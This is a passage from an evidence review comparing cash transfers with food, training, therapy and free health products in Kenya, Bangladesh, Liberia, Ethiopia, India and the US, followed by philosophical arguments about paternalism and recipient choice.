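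### Neighbours and newborns in Kenya

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied recipients and their neighbours in 653 villages in western Kenya, where GiveDirectly gave more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, or about 75% of a recipient household's annual spending. The researchers randomly chose areas where two-thirds of villages would receive cash and areas where one-third would, to compare people surrounded by different amounts of new money.

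Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were consuming 13% more, roughly the same gain as recipients. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50. They tentatively attribute these results to businesses' spare capacity. The average non-farm business saw fewer than two customers an hour, so it could sell more without hiring anyone or raising prices. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chaired its board.

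The Kenyan villages were close together and near a main road, so the result may not hold in isolated places like the Philippine villages where cash raised food prices. In Rwanda, fewer than a fifth of households got aid, and most sums were far smaller. McIntosh and Zeitlin found hardly any effect on villages as a whole at equal cost, apart from better health knowledge and more vaccination where Gikuriro operated. GiveDirectly is now trying a larger scale, paying about $700 each to as many as 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi, according to Knight (2026) in *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy*.

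Walker, Shankar and colleagues later collected records of more than 100,000 births in the same Kenyan villages for *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (2025). Without the cash, about 40 of every 1,000 babies in eligible households died before their first birthday. The transfers, including their effects on neighbours, cut that rate by 48% and deaths before age five by 45%.

Deaths fell most when a household was receiving money in the month of the birth, and money that came before the pregnancy had essentially no benefit. Hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Women in late pregnancy or the first three months after birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of 53%. Deaths also fell most in households whose later consumption rose least, which suggests that some families gave up future income for the sake of mother and baby.

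The Kenyan results support choice more strongly than the Rwandan ones. Families used the money for hospital care and rest, which a food parcel could not have provided, and a consumption survey would have missed the value of resting. A giver could still improve the results by choosing when to pay, without restricting how people spend the money. The timing also casts doubt on the fall in child deaths in Rwanda, because the children there had already been born when the money arrived, as Walker and colleagues note.

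### Weaker results in the United States

Baby's First Years recruited 1,000 mothers with incomes below the poverty line from hospitals in four American metropolitan areas, shortly after they gave birth in 2018 and 2019. It randomly assigned 400 to receive $333 a month and 600 to receive $20, with no conditions. Noble, Magnuson and colleagues (2025) tested the children after four years. *The Effect of a Monthly Unconditional Cash Transfer on Children's Development* reports no significant effect on language, self-control and attention, behaviour or brain activity, the four main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance. Early results had suggested a difference in brain activity at age one.

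The researchers planned the study to detect effects of about 0.20 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones. Mothers with the larger payments spent more money on books and toys and more time reading to their children, but they did not report less hardship or stress. The payments continued after the children turned four, and *Household Income and Child Development in the First Years of Life* (2026), from Baby's First Years, sets out plans for analysing follow-ups at ages six and eight.

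OpenResearch, an American nonprofit, tested larger payments. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that people with the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours less a week and had about $1,500 a year less income, excluding the payments. In a companion paper, Sarah Miller and colleagues reported that stress fell and food security improved at first, but these gains faded, and physical health did not improve.

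These results differ from those in poorer countries partly because researchers measured different things. Most of the clear gains in the analysis by Crosta and colleagues were in consumption, income and assets, while Baby's First Years measured children's mental development. Noble and colleagues cite a trial of monthly cash in Ecuador that also found no overall effect on early childhood development. Cash may do little for child development in any country.

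The size of the payments also matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Kenyan households received payments worth three-quarters of their annual spending within eight months, far more in relative terms than the $313 monthly difference between the two groups' payments in Baby's First Years. But OpenResearch's payments raised household incomes by about 40% for three years without improving physical health.

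A more convincing reason is that money solves different problems in different places. In rural Kenya, a few dollars could determine whether a woman gave birth in a hospital, and a lump sum could buy the equipment for a small business. Poor Americans can often already get food aid and public health insurance, so extra cash is less likely to remove a single obstacle that matters a lot. Crosta and colleagues found similar effects in poorer and less poor countries, which is evidence against the idea that cash works better in poorer places, but none of their countries was rich. The American trials also overlapped with the pandemic, when federal payments went to both groups and may have obscured the difference between them.

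Neither American trial compared cash with a service of equal cost, so their results don't show that an agency would have chosen better. Some of the apparent weakness also depends on whose goals are used to judge the results. Kenyan mothers worked less around the time of birth, and more of their babies survived. An American who uses $1,000 a month to work an hour less each week has gained free time, but this counts as a loss in a study of earnings.

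## Cash with advice or a spending plan

The Rwandan trial compared nutrition training with cash, and at equal cost neither made children measurably taller. Two trials in Bangladesh gave some mothers both training and cash, and let them decide how to spend the money. Later trials, which paired cash with a spending plan in Liberia and with group therapy in Ethiopia, had more mixed results.

### Cash and nutrition lessons in Bangladesh

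*Which Kinds of Social Safety Net Transfers Work Best* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2016) describes the two trials that the World Food Programme ran in Bangladesh from May 2012 to April 2014, one in the northwest and one in the south. Each trial covered 250 villages and, in each village, ten poor households with a child under two. In both regions, villages were randomly assigned to get cash, food, half of each or nothing. A fifth group of villages got nutrition lessons along with cash in the northwest, where roads and markets were good, and along with food in the south, where floods are frequent and markets work less well.

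The cash was 1,500 taka (about $19) a month, roughly a quarter of what a poor rural household spent. The food was 30 kilos of rice, 2 kilos of lentils and 2 litres of fortified cooking oil, which together cost the same as the cash when the trials began. The aid always went to mothers. Because the cash was sent by phone, the organisers gave every household a handset, even those that got no aid, so that the cash groups wouldn't have the extra benefit of a phone.

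The lessons took an hour a week. A trained woman from the village used songs, demonstrations and role-play to teach hygiene, breastfeeding, vitamins and minerals, and what to feed a baby who has started solid food. Once a month the mothers came alone, on the day they collected their aid. For the other sessions, the organisers also invited husbands and mothers-in-law, who have a large say in what a family buys and how it raises children. The teachers also visited homes and held monthly meetings with village heads, religious leaders and schoolteachers.

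| Help | Region | Effect on children's height for age |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Both | None detected |
| Food | Both | None detected |
| Half cash, half food | Both | None detected |
| Cash with lessons | Northwest | +0.25 SD |
| Food with lessons | South | None detected |

Cash with lessons also cut stunting by 7.8 percentage points, according to Ahmed, Hoddinott and Roy (2024), in *Food transfers, cash transfers, behavior change communication and child nutrition*. A stunted child is more than two standard deviations shorter than the international norm for their age. This is a large effect. The payments totaled about $450 over two years, not much less than the largest transfer in Rwanda, which had no clear effect on height.

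### Why the same money did more

Money helps a child grow only if the family spends it on something the child lacks, and many families did not know what that was. A mother who thinks rice is enough for a one-year-old will spend extra cash on other things, but knowing that the child needs eggs or fish does not help if she cannot afford them. When a family lacks both money and this knowledge, providing only one may achieve little.

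The results from the northwest fit this explanation. Mothers who got cash with lessons scored 19.4 percentage points higher on questions about feeding young children, while aid without lessons made little or no difference to what mothers knew. Nearly every kind of aid led households to acquire more calories, but Ahmed and colleagues found that households given cash with lessons had the largest increase and the biggest shift towards animal foods. Tauseef, who analysed the same data separately, also found that the lessons led families to eat more meat, eggs, dairy products, fruit and vegetables.

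The explanation also fits Rwanda, where no family got both substantial training and money to spend.

It is harder to explain why food with lessons failed. Mothers in the south learned about as much as those in the northwest. Their ration contained no eggs, milk or meat, but it supplied less rice than their families would have eaten anyway, so it should have freed money to buy those foods. Perhaps the south's poorer markets made them harder to get. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that cash with lessons worked better than food with lessons, but they didn't test both in the same region, so the difference could come from the region rather than the type of aid.

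The trials also had no villages that got lessons without aid, so we cannot tell how much the lessons would have done by themselves. Cash with lessons also cost more than cash alone, because the lessons came on top of the same 1,500 taka. A comparison like Rwanda's would have given another group of villages extra cash equal to the cost of the lessons. Nobody tested this, but a modest increase would probably not have matched the lessons, since 1,500 taka a month had no detectable effect on growth.

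### Informing and steering

Guidance can leave the decision to recipients and still press them strongly toward one choice. It informs people when it gives them facts about their options or helps them understand those facts, and it steers them when it makes one option easier to choose or the others more awkward or costly. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what happens to someone who listens and then does something else. A mother in Rwanda who read GiveDirectly's leaflet and spent the money on a roof faced no consequence except having less money for food. A mother in Bangladesh who spent hers on a roof after a lesson would see the teacher again the next week, perhaps with her mother-in-law, who had heard the same lesson.

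The Bangladeshi programme did both. The lessons clearly informed the mothers, as the test scores show. But mothers had to attend regularly to get their aid, and the organisers deliberately enlisted relatives and local leaders to encourage new habits. The condition applied only to attendance, so mothers could still spend the cash as they liked, which restricted them much less than a voucher would. Most of them presumably already wanted their children to be healthy, so any paternalism here was weak in Dworkin's terms, because it concerned the means to an end they shared.

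We cannot tell from the trials how much of the gain came from the facts and how much from the social pressure, but one result suggests that the facts were not the only cause. *Transfers, nutrition programming, and economic well-being* reports that adding lessons to cash or food led to larger gains in both consumption and assets, even though spending more on a child's diet might be expected to leave a family with less to invest. Ahmed and colleagues found that families who got cash with lessons also started new ways of earning money, which then paid for better food. Since lessons on breastfeeding and handwashing don't teach business skills, the weekly meetings may have helped by giving women more confidence, more influence at home, or more contact with neighbours who had ideas for earning money.

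A trial could separate these explanations by teaching some mothers the same facts privately, with no attendance rule, and giving others the full programme of meetings. If the private lessons worked as well, an agency could drop the pressure without reducing the benefit.

### Spending plans for couples in Liberia

In Liberia, the guidance contained hardly any facts. Government cash aid there usually goes to a woman in the household, and some men complained of being left out. The government and GiveDirectly, with World Bank funding, designed an alternative that paid both partners equally. According to NPR's *Needy couples got cash and a spending plan* (2026), more than 2,300 households received $750 each in four instalments, starting in 2022.

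The researchers set out to randomly assign 211 rural communities to three groups: cash, cash with a planning session, and no aid. In the session, a staff member spent about 45 minutes with a couple and asked how they meant to use the money. The couple then recorded their four main priorities in the empty boxes on a poster, which also had a picture of a happy family. Those who could not write used stickers, such as a stack of books for education or a stethoscope for health care. Couples kept the poster and could hang it up as a reminder.

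One participant, a farm worker named Christian, agreed with her husband on education, food and home repairs. She paid school fees for their five children, bought rice and repaid debt, while he bought solar lights and cement for the leaking roof.

The session was cheap compared with the $750. In *Better Together?*, Gupta, Leight and colleagues (2026) found that couples who made a plan put more of the cash into productive investments than couples who got only cash. Their economic outcomes were 0.16 standard deviations better as a result. The researchers followed the couples for a year, so the trial doesn't show whether the investments kept producing returns after that.

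However, the sessions also increased violence between partners in the households at highest risk of conflict before the programme. High-risk couples who received only the cash showed no such increase. The researchers had planned from the start to compare couples by their earlier level of conflict, so they are less likely to have found the pattern by searching through many subgroups.

People working on such programmes had expected the opposite. GiveDirectly, describing an earlier pilot of spending plans with 80 Kenyan households, reasoned that many couples fight about money, so agreeing on a plan and sticking to it might reduce conflict. Cash by itself also tends to help. *Can Safety Nets Reduce Gender-Based Violence?*, a 2024 World Bank note, finds that cash transfers reduce partner violence in a range of settings, with the caveat that the average hides groups of women at higher risk.

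Gupta and her colleagues suggest two explanations. When partners have openly agreed to a plan, each has grounds to confront the other for breaking it. Alternatively, planning may have given women more say over the money, directly or through the investments that followed, and some men may have reacted violently to losing control.

If the first explanation is right, the plan caused harm by steering. The staff did not tell couples what to buy, although their questions about schooling or starting a business, and the stickers for approved-sounding purposes, may have suggested certain choices. The session mainly made it harder for either partner to change their mind. Someone with a private plan can drop it when a child falls ill or a better idea comes along, but in Liberia the other partner had a record of the plan on the wall.

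The second explanation points to a problem with giving options to a household. Ahmed and colleagues (2016) note that older economic models treat a family as one decision-maker, so it doesn't matter which member gets the money. In newer models, family members bargain with each other, and who gets the money matters a great deal. Help that widens a couple's options can widen one partner's while narrowing the other's. Greco, Gulesci and colleagues (2026), in *Empowerment or protection?*, describe a related trade-off in Uganda, where digital payments gave women more autonomy, while cash that both partners knew about encouraged cooperation.

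The trial shows that the planning session caused both the economic gain and the violence. But the session combined a conversation, a joint commitment and a poster as a visible reminder, and we cannot tell which of these mattered. An agency might be able to keep the conversation and drop the poster. It could also ask about past violence, as the researchers did, and leave high-risk couples out of joint planning. Making the session optional would protect women less, because a woman with a violent partner may not be free to refuse.

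### Cash and therapy in Ethiopia

Poverty and depression can both undermine a person's ability to use the options they have. Therapy aims to improve that ability without changing the facts the person has or the appeal of each option. Hidrobo, Alderman and colleagues, in *Can cash and therapy work in conflict settings?*, tested this in 252 Ethiopian villages between 2022 and 2024. They followed 3,055 people from poor households who had symptoms of mild to moderate depression or trouble functioning day to day.

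The trial divided villages into four groups. One got a single payment of about $279 per participant, one got group therapy, one got the therapy and then the cash, and one got nothing extra. Participants were already clients of Ethiopia's national safety net, so the trial measured what cash and therapy added to ordinary aid. According to CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, the World Health Organization developed the therapy, which consisted of five 90-minute sessions over five weeks. Community health staff without specialist training taught people to manage stress, tackle practical problems and find support from others.

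In *What is the best way to tackle poverty in Ethiopia?*, Melissa Hidrobo told Tanis (2026) that mental health improved greatly right after the therapy, but the improvement had gone when the researchers returned about 16 months after the start. People who got only therapy were no better off economically and spent slightly less time earning money. Those who got only cash had more livestock and savings and spent more time earning money, but their mental health had not improved much.

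People who got both cash and therapy had the largest gains in economic outcomes and in skills such as reducing tension and finding social support. The combination did not significantly improve mental health across the whole sample, although Hidrobo and colleagues write in their opening summary that it improves mental health in conflict settings. Their detailed results show a benefit only where there was little or no fighting. Among households with no exposure to conflict, the combination improved mental health by 0.18 standard deviations and economic outcomes by 0.29.

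Fighting spread through the study villages in the Amhara region during the trial, and armed groups robbed and terrorised people there. Almost all the benefits came from the other region, Oromia. The fighting was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the regions may explain part of the gap. But the fighting could plausibly have reduced the benefits, because a short course in managing stress would probably do little for someone whose husband has just been killed, and a cow bought with the cash is worth less if armed men can take it.

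Frank Schilbach, an economist at MIT who did not work on the trial, told Tanis that mental health support can change distressed people's lives only if they also have opportunities, such as education or jobs. He also wanted to know whether the programme was cost-effective. As in Bangladesh, giving people both kinds of help cost more, and no group received extra cash equal to the cost of the therapy.

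Small amounts of money and support may not be enough for very poor households. *Can simpler, cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver?* (Leight, Gilligan and colleagues, 2026) reports on another Ethiopian trial, in which a cheaper package of cash and support produced modest gains in savings and livestock income but no lasting improvement in consumption or food security.

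## What recipients ask for and why givers restrict them

Most trials so far have measured diets, savings, children's growth or mental health. Fewer researchers have asked recipients whether the aid made them feel respected, or which form they wanted. The answers are less favourable to cash than economists usually expect.

### Cash and the feeling of respect

The most direct test comes from Kenya. *Evaluating the impact of recipient choice in aid provision* (Shapiro, 2017) describes three groups of 1,000 people, with each group offered a different programme: farm training ($15 a person), seeds and fertiliser ($35 or $75, depending on the crop), or 25 vaccinated chicks with feed ($120). A computer decided who in each group got the programme and who got its cost in cash. In a summary for the AEA RCT Registry, a public database of economics trials, Shapiro reports that cash and the programmes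 affected people's material lives about equally, but cash recipients felt more autonomous and more respected.

GiveDirectly quotes a Kenyan man who had received its cash and help from another charity's livestock scheme: "If I had wanted a pig pen, I would have just bought one." In its survey, 95% of recipients preferred cash, but GiveDirectly is a cash charity and the people it surveyed had just received cash.

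The World Food Programme gave refugees in Kenya's Kalobeyei settlement $14 each a month, which they could spend only on food, excluding alcohol, at licensed shops. In June 2019 it lifted the restriction for 1,050 households in one part of the settlement and kept it for about 7,000 others. *The Freedom to Choose* (Siu, Sterck and Rodgers, 2021) compared the two groups five months later. The households in the comparison had arrived at about the same time and had similar backgrounds, though they had not been assigned to the groups at random.

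People with unrestricted money were 0.18 standard deviations more satisfied with their lives and ate no worse. Among households whose money was restricted, 69% had resold food in the past month to get cash, typically at 18% below the shop price for maize and 38% below for wheat flour. The satisfaction result is fragile, because it could be due to chance in one version of the analysis that left out some controls.

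Only 39% of those who received unrestricted money said they preferred it, while 59% thought it was much the same as restricted money. Siu and colleagues attribute this to debt. Nearly nine in ten households owed money to their food shop, and shopkeepers held debtors' payment cards as security. A family whose card is held by a shopkeeper has gained a formal freedom but little capability in Sen's sense. Lifting the restriction helped households more if they did not depend on one shop.

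### Many recipients ask for food

Khera (2014), in *Cash vs. In-kind Transfers*, surveyed more than 1,200 rural households in nine Indian states and found that two-thirds preferred food to cash. The preference was stronger where the government's ration shops worked well. People also worried about self-control and the difficulty of switching to a new system.

Ethiopia's national safety net pays some people in grain, some in cash and some in both. *Payment modality preferences* (Hirvonen and Hoddinott, 2018) uses five surveys between 2006 and 2014, in which 45% of responses favoured all food and only 12% all cash. Three-quarters of the households had tried both. They often preferred food even though it was harder to collect. In 2014 the typical journey to the collection point, nearly always on foot, took two hours for food and one for cash, and 29% of food recipients had to spend the night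 there.

Prices explain much of this. Between 2006 and 2008 the programme raised its daily cash wage from 6 to 8 birr, but food prices rose so fast that the wage lost about half its purchasing power. The food wage stayed at three kilos of grain. The share of households wanting only food rose from 37% to 60%. *In-kind transfers as insurance*, an article in the *American Economic Review*, argues more generally that rations work as insurance if prices tend to rise when a household most needs extra money, as they do for poor households in India.

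When Hirvonen and Hoddinott asked for reasons in 2018, 59% of those who wanted at least some food said cash would buy less grain, while 51% of those who wanted at least some cash said it would buy more. Most people in both groups were comparing amounts of grain, so their answers are weak evidence about how much they value freedom of choice.

Preferences also change with experience. When three Indian territories replaced subsidised grain with bank transfers, the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar surveyed more than 6,000 households. In IDR's *How to make Direct Benefit Transfers work for the people* (2019), they report that two-thirds preferred the old rations after six months, but two-thirds preferred cash after 18 months. By then, payments had become more reliable, and people had come to value the choice and the better grain they could buy.

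Who gives the aid matters too. In *Is In-kind Kinder than Cash?*, Kassirer, Jami and Kouchaki (2024) offered 500 people in Kibera, a poor part of Nairobi, either groceries or money to buy groceries, each worth about $5. About 88% of those offered groceries collected them, compared with about 80% of those offered money. Neither group knew the value in advance, so some people offered money may have stayed away because they expected less.

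The researchers then asked Americans to imagine being short of food and being offered help. When the help came from a charity, people were more willing to accept groceries than money (6.2 against 5.5 on a seven-point scale). When it came from the government, they were about equally willing to accept either, and money made them feel less ashamed than food did. Kassirer and colleagues suggest that sharing food feels like friendship, while money feels like payment, which is embarrassing for someone who has given nothing in return. Citizens have already paid taxes, so money from the government feels more like a fair exchange.

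### Reasons to give up an option

An extra option can hurt people who expect to be tempted by it, though economists usually assume it can't, because a person can ignore it. Of the Ethiopians who wanted food, 22% said that cash is easier to misuse, since it can go all at once while a sack of grain lasts. Economists call a limit that people place on their own later choices a commitment device. Someone who asks for grain for this reason is using judgment, like someone who leaves their bank card at home before going to a bar.

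An option can also hurt when other people can demand that you use it. Ideas for India's *In-kind transfers* (2024) describes an experiment in the slums of Nashik, a city in western India. Researchers asked each household's food buyer, usually a woman, to choose between cash and 5 kilos of rice, worth 160 rupees in the market, for each of nine cash amounts from 50 to 500 rupees. Each person then drew one of the amounts from a bag and received what they had chosen for that amount, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

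Women in households headed by a man valued the rice at 190 rupees on average, more than it cost in the shops. Women who headed their own households valued it at 151. These averages are rough because the researchers had to assume a value for anyone who refused even 500 rupees. Women in the first group probably valued the rice more because it gave them more control than cash. Rice goes into the food budget, which the woman manages, while her husband may claim part of any cash. If she expects to lose a sixth of the cash, she needs 192 rupees to keep 160.

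### What givers want

Givers who insist on food may have quite different reasons from recipients who ask for it. In *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025) had 1,997 American adults make decisions about whether a recipient of SNAP, the food benefit, would get a monthly food box costing $55 to $75 or gift cards, for six months. The cards couldn't buy groceries but could buy almost anything else, including alcohol, tobacco and lottery tickets at petrol stations. Participants knew there was a one in 20 chance that their recipient was real, in which case one of their decisions would take effect.

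In one set of decisions, participants could impose the food box or let the recipient choose between the box and the cards. In another, they had to choose for the recipient. The value of the cards varied from nothing to $130. Only 8% of participants never restricted the recipient, and another 12% restricted the recipient only when the cards were worthless. When the cards were worth as much as the box cost, about 52% imposed the box.

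Concern for health does not explain this. Participants deciding about a box that met heart-health guidelines restricted recipients about as often as those deciding about a box that matched the usual diet of SNAP recipients. Disapproval of vice did matter. Participants who read the true statement that drinking is common among recipients restricted more than those who read the also true statement that recipients spend half as much on alcohol as the typical American adult.

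Many participants also seemed to dislike giving the recipient a choice. They cared what the recipient wanted, because when they had to choose for the recipient, they changed their decisions after learning it. Anyone who wants to please a stranger but is unsure of their tastes should let the stranger choose. Yet 40% of participants stopped imposing the box at the same card value at which they would have picked the cards themselves, so they gave no extra weight to the chance that the recipient knew better.

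Ambuehl and colleagues call this reluctance the "subjection motive" and estimate that without it, 29% would have imposed the box instead of 52%. Without concern for the recipient's welfare, the figure would have fallen only to 45%, and without fixed beliefs about what aid is for, to 44%. These estimates come from a statistical model, and the subjection motive broadly covers enjoying control, thinking the recipient undeserving and following social norms, among other things. Conservatives restricted recipients more than liberals did. There was also some evidence that participants, mainly conservatives, restricted black recipients more than white ones.

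Participants overestimated by more than 50% how much recipients valued the food. According to the model, correct beliefs would have cut the share imposing the box from 52% to 29%. Correcting people's beliefs in practice may have less effect. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study of very poor Kenyans who overestimated how much their peers spent on alcohol and cigarettes. Learning the truth barely changed their willingness to restrict those peers.

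Other givers value recipients' freedom to choose. In another study that Ambuehl and colleagues cite, people were willing to pay to let tenants facing eviction choose between cash and a lawyer, even when they expected the tenants to take the cash. However, they could not impose the lawyer, so the study does not show that they would have refrained from doing so if they could.

### Harm and insult

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never merely for that adult's own good. He thought people usually know their own circumstances best, outsiders who interfere tend to misjudge them, and people develop their abilities by making choices. Mill's principle does not forbid giving someone a food parcel, because that coerces nobody, but his reasons still count against it. The American participants who overestimated the appeal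 of the food box made the kind of mistake he expected.

Another objection applies even when the giver is right. Philosophers such as Seana Shiffrin argue that paternalism is insulting because it treats adults as unable to run their own lives. MacKay (2019), in *Basic Income, Cash Transfers, and Welfare State Paternalism*, gives the example of a host who keeps no soda in the house during his sister's visit because he doesn't trust her to drink it in moderation. She is free to buy her own and may be healthier without it, but she could reasonably resent his distrust.

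MacKay therefore defines a government policy as paternalistic if it is meant for people's own good, lacks their consent, and is motivated by or expresses a low opinion of their ability to decide. Aid in kind may not meet any one of these conditions, so MacKay denies that it is always paternalistic or that the charge of paternalism always favours cash. An Ethiopian who asks for grain and gets it has consented. Kenyan authorities legally limited the refugees' money because they feared it could finance terrorism, which is a concern about other people. An American who imposes a food box because they enjoy control is not being paternalistic either, since they are not trying to help, but the restriction is harder to defend because they cannot claim good intentions.

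If food were inherently insulting, recipients should feel less respected when they get it. Shapiro's results offer some support for this, although the study compared cash with farm programmes, not food. Results from Kassirer and colleagues suggest that the message depends on the relationship between giver and recipient. People felt more cared for when a charity offered food, and more ashamed when the government did. These feelings are a reason to doubt that cash is always the more respectful gift, although they do not settle the matter, since the sister might never notice that the soda was missing.

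### Children, taxpayers and self-control

Mill did not extend his principle to children, and a parent who spends a child's food money on something else may be harming the child. This is a good reason for some restrictions. In Mexico, children in villages that got food went on to do better at school than those in villages that got cash. But cash saved the lives of many Kenyan babies, partly by letting their mothers rest, so protecting children does not always mean giving food. Concern for children also doesn't explain the American participants' choices, since they were about as restrictive whether or not the recipient had a small child.

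Taxpayers may feel entitled to decide how recipients spend the aid they fund. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Ambuehl and colleagues quote, argues that people who dislike the conditions on aid can decline it and live on their own money, but that is a weak reply to someone who cannot afford to eat. Critics of in-kind aid sometimes err the other way by assuming that recipients are already owed cash, which is the point in dispute. MacKay gives the example of repaying a $50 debt with a bookshop gift card, which wrongs the lender only because the lender was owed cash.

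A better practical argument for restrictions is that they can increase aid. Ambuehl and colleagues cite surveys and experiments in which people gave more when they could restrict how recipients used it. A family might prefer $60 of food to $40 in cash, and if voters will support only those amounts, insisting on cash would hurt the family. But taxpayers gain little control over spending if the family would have spent at least $60 on food anyway.

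Self-control is a weaker reason to restrict everyone. In Kalobeyei, households with unrestricted money spent more on things like tobacco, alcohol and meals out, but only about $1.10 more a month, with no detectable harm to their diets. In Rwanda, people who reported problems with self-control did no better with the more restrictive kinds of aid. The Ethiopians who worried about misusing cash could say so when asked, which is a reason to offer food to people who want it.

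### Giving cash or asking

If respect means honouring people's wishes, an agency should ask which form of aid they want. Muralidharan and his co-authors propose letting Indian households choose between grain and cash each month, using the electronic machines in ration shops. In an earlier proposal, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2011) argued that even if most households want cash, those who do not may be among the most vulnerable. In the three territories, a single policy for everyone would have gone against the wishes of about one in three households at either date.

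*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* (Shapiro, 2019) gives a reason to expect little material benefit from asking recipients what they want. Before the aid arrived, Shapiro asked people how much cash they would accept in place of the programme. Six months later, he found no meaningful difference in consumption, food security, assets, psychological well-being or even feelings of autonomy between those who got the option they valued more and those who did not. But chance decided what people received, so the trial tested the effect of getting what they wanted, not of making the decision. The moral case for asking does not depend on a measurable benefit.

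Asking recipients whether they want food or cash costs money, because the agency then has to run both a food supply and a payment system. If it can afford only one, cash is usually the better choice where markets work and payments keep up with prices. Recipients can buy food with cash, but refugees who resold food to get cash lost 18% or more.

A monthly choice between rice and cash does not help a woman whose husband can press her to pick cash every time. In Nashik, the researchers saw signs that couples renegotiated the household budget over the three rounds of the experiment. An agency could instead let her choose in private and keep to that choice for a year. Mill set a limit on such arrangements when he denied that people may sell themselves into slavery, since that would end their freedom for good. A year of rice is a far smaller commitment, and she can choose again when it ends.

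## Free bed nets and treated water

The strongest case for letting the giver choose what help to provide comes from insecticide-treated bed nets and chlorine for drinking water. Both cost little and protect children's lives, yet many poor families don't buy them even at a small fraction of their cost. A family can usually tell whether it has enough food, but it is much harder to tell whether a product has prevented an illness.

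### Nets at four prices

In the 2000s, aid agencies mostly agreed on subsidising bed nets in malarial parts of Africa but disagreed about whether to charge anything for them. Supporters of a small charge argued that it would screen out people who wouldn't use a net, and that people are more likely to use something they have paid for.

Cohen and Dupas (2010), in *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, tested this at 20 prenatal clinics in western Kenya. They randomly chose five clinics to give pregnant women free nets, eleven to sell them nets at one of three prices, and four to offer none. Even the highest price, $0.60, reflected a 90% subsidy and was below the $0.75 that local clinics normally charged.

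| Price of a net | Clinics | Women who took one |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 99% |
| $0.15 | 5 | 92% |
| $0.30 | 3 | 82% |
| $0.60 | 3 | about 40% |

Interviewers later made surprise visits to 226 women who had taken nets. About 62% said they were using the net, and the interviewers saw it hanging in 57% of homes. Women who got nets free used them about as often as women who paid, though too few women bought at $0.60 to rule out a modest difference. More than 90% of women still had their nets, and no second-hand market appeared. Many of those not yet using the net were saving it for the baby or waiting for an old one to wear out.

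The trial also tested whether paying for a net makes people use it more. At clinics that charged, some women who had already put their money on the counter got a surprise chance to draw a discount from a basket. They had all been willing to pay the posted price, so any difference in use would have come from the payment itself. Cohen and Dupas found no difference, although this sample was small too.

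Charging also did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Anaemia is a common sign of repeated malaria, but buyers were no more anaemic than women at the clinics that had no nets. Those who paid $0.60 were more likely to be able to read and had spent more on transport, which suggests that the price partly selected for wealthier women.

Cohen and Dupas estimate that 65% of women were using one of the nets where they were free, compared with 15% where they cost $0.60. The 15% figure is probably too low, because the calculation includes every surveyed woman who declined a net but only some of those who bought one. If 40% bought nets and 62% of them used them, coverage would be about 25%, still far below the 65% at clinics where nets were free.

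Free nets cost the donor more per woman but protect many more children. Under nine sets of assumptions about how nets work, Cohen and Dupas estimate that free distribution would save 11 to 38 children's lives per 1,000 women, compared with 4 to 16 if the nets were sold for $0.60. The cost per life saved was lower with free nets in five of the nine cases and higher in four, so the case for free nets depends more on how many lives they save than on the cost of saving each one. According to J-PAL, this trial and similar ones helped persuade governments and agencies to reduce charges for preventive health products.

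Kenyan women already knew about nets from years of advertising, and the clinics were supposed to explain why nets mattered. People might use an unfamiliar product less, or assume it is poor quality because it is free.

### Chlorine at home and at the well

Demand for chlorine is just as sensitive to price. In rural Kenya, 60% of households given free bottles treated their water, compared with under 10% of those who had to pay $0.30 a bottle, according to J-PAL's *Community chlorine dispensers for better health*. *Social Engineering*, a 2011 paper on these experiments by Michael Kremer, Edward Miguel and colleagues, reports that information and marketing did little to increase use.

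The researchers then put free chlorine dispensers next to wells and springs and paid a local person to promote them. The share of households treating their water rose by 53 percentage points, and the increase lasted 30 months, long after payments to the promoters had stopped. By 2018, the nonprofit Evidence Action and its partners had installed more than 27,000 dispensers in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. J-PAL puts the cost as low as $1.28 per person per year. Evidence Action reported that a little over half of people used the dispensers, so a large minority declined chlorine even when it was free and nearby.

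Child deaths are too rare for most trials to detect whether water treatment prevents them. Kremer, Luby and colleagues (2023), in *Water Treatment And Child Mortality*, found 52 randomized trials of cleaner water and asked the researchers who ran them for any records of deaths, published or not. In the latest version of their analysis, which combines 18 trials, water treatment lowered the odds of a child dying before age five by 24% to 27%. They expect a 23% reduction in a new setting and estimate that saving a year of healthy life costs $28 to $72, depending on how people get chlorine for their water.

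In *Evaluation 1 of "Water Treatment and Child Mortality"*, Sharma Waddington and Masset (2024) had "major concerns" about how Kremer and colleagues conducted, reported and interpreted their analysis. Sharma Waddington, Masset and other colleagues (2023) had reviewed studies of toilets and handwashing as well as water in *Impact on childhood mortality of interventions to improve drinking water*. They found 17% lower odds of child death, most consistently when households got more water, whether or not it was treated. They judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias.

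The American charity evaluator GiveWell estimates in *Water Quality Interventions* that chlorination reduces child deaths by about 14% in low-income settings, but does not consider the evidence strong. In a single Kenyan trial, four years of free chlorine cut deaths before age five by 1.4 percentage points, or 63%, according to Haushofer, Kremer and colleagues' *Water Treatment and Child Mortality* (2021). The margin of error runs from 0.3 to 2.5 points, a range that includes GiveWell's 14%. Chlorine probably saves children's lives, but perhaps only about 60% as many as the expected 23% reduction implies. If so, each year of healthy life would cost roughly $45 to $120, which is still cheap.

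### Why people don't buy them

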